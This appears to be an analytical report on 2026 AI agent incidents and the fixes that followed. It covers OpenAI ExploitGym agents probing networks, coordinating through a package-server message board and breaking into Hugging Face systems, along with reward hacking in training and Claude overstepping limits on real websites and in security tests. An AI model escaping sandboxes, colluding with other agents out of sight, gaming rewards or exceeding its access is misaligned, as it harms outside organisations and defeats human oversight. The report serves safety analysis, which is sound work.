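On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had much of the information they needed. A monitoring tool had detected agents probing the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

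OpenAI adds that the leaders who handled the server's failure on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant, although one internal team had seen signs of it in May and responders had described it in June. Moving a trust boundary would not have given the leaders that information. An STPA analyst would treat this as a missing command and missing feedback, and ask who had the authority to stop a run and what they needed to know.

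Training had also rewarded the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

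An experiment at Anthropic suggests that such rewards can have wide effects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 exercises it could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The original model and several publicly available ones did so less. Anthropic chose exercises with known defects, so the experiment shows that cheating in training can produce this behaviour, but not how much of OpenAI's incident it explains.

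The test itself made matters worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, that makes an unsolved one about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board.

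A tighter boundary would have limited what the agents could do about an impossible task, but it would not have given them a reason to stop trying. To have that reason, they needed an acceptable way to report that a task was broken, and training that rewarded them for using it.

### A hundredfold difference from the same model

After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. Running the model with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the underlying rates. METR did not check the figure because its investigation didn't cover how well safeguards work.

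If the result holds up, a model's tendency to misbehave depends on its environment as well as its weights. Reassuring figures from a product and alarming behaviour in a bare test environment are then each weak evidence of how the same model will behave in the other setting. An engineer who asks only whether a model is aligned will get an answer that depends on where its behaviour was measured.

A reduction of that size is worth having even for an engineer who treats the model as untrusted. Suppose *n* agents run independently, each tries to break out with probability *p*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. The chance of at least one escape is

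1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*.

The figures in this table are invented, with *n* = 10,000.

| | *p* | *q* | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improved | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Tendency cut 100-fold | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| Boundary made 100 times stronger | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Both | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the formula, better behaviour and a stronger boundary reduce risk equally, and having both reduces it much more than having either alone. In practice they differ in two ways. Engineers can test a boundary without the model's cooperation, whereas *p* can change with a new prompt, a longer time limit or the next round of training. The formula also assumes that agents are independent, but on the message board one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, so a single success could raise *q* for all of them.

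The production setup relies partly on telling the model to stay within bounds, so it doesn't by itself show that agents can't reach the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's boundary had a flaw, and the model had strong reasons to look for one. Improving either the boundary or the model would have helped.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic reported a milder set of cases on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude:

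- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting round limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip that began "I may have information regarding this case." Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

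The false tip contrasts most clearly with the Hugging Face break-in because anyone can use a police tip form, so Claude did not have to defeat a safeguard. An engineer reviewing the model's connections could have written "Through the web, the model could submit a false report", and a rule that let agents read pages but not submit forms should have prevented it. But the engineer would have had to distinguish submitting a form from reading a page, although both use the same connection.

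Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier incidents that fall between these two. In each, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during a security test. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. The last step of the threat-modelling procedure, checking the diagram against the system as built, is meant to catch boundaries like this one, which existed only on the diagram.

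The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The testers had set limits on the exercise, but the open connection let the model exceed them.

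### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their networks, their monitoring and their training. Some of Anthropic's changes came in August, before the October report.

| Problem | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can get out. | High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another service. Two separate layers of network restrictions surround them. | Security tests have no internet access by default, and staff verify this before each one. High-risk tests run in stronger sandboxes. |
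| People intervene too late. | Software reads the reasoning of the more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools, and alerts staff. | Software blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. |
| Tasks and training encourage cheating. | Training rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions. | Testers confirm that tasks are solvable and tell the model what is out of bounds. Staff review training exercises for ways to cheat. |

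OpenAI says its new network design assumes that any single run, service or machine may be compromised. This is close to treating the model as an untrusted principal, and it extends the distrust to the services around the model. The old design depended on the package server withstanding attacks by the agents, whereas the new one is supposed to stay secure even if such a server fails.

The change to shutdowns may matter as much. In June, responders needed a reason to stop the run. For the most severe alerts, they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If both steps take the full time, an agent acting every ten seconds could take 360 more actions in that hour. An hour's delay would still have been short enough to interrupt the 13-hour advance through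 Hugging Face's systems, but it is too long to stop an agent that needs only a few minutes.

These measures have delayed model training. OpenAI paused one stage of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic stopped some of its training for several weeks.

After the October cases, Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This protects outside websites without relying on Claude's judgement, but Anthropic can no longer use these evaluations to observe directly how Claude behaves on real websites, where customers will continue to use it.
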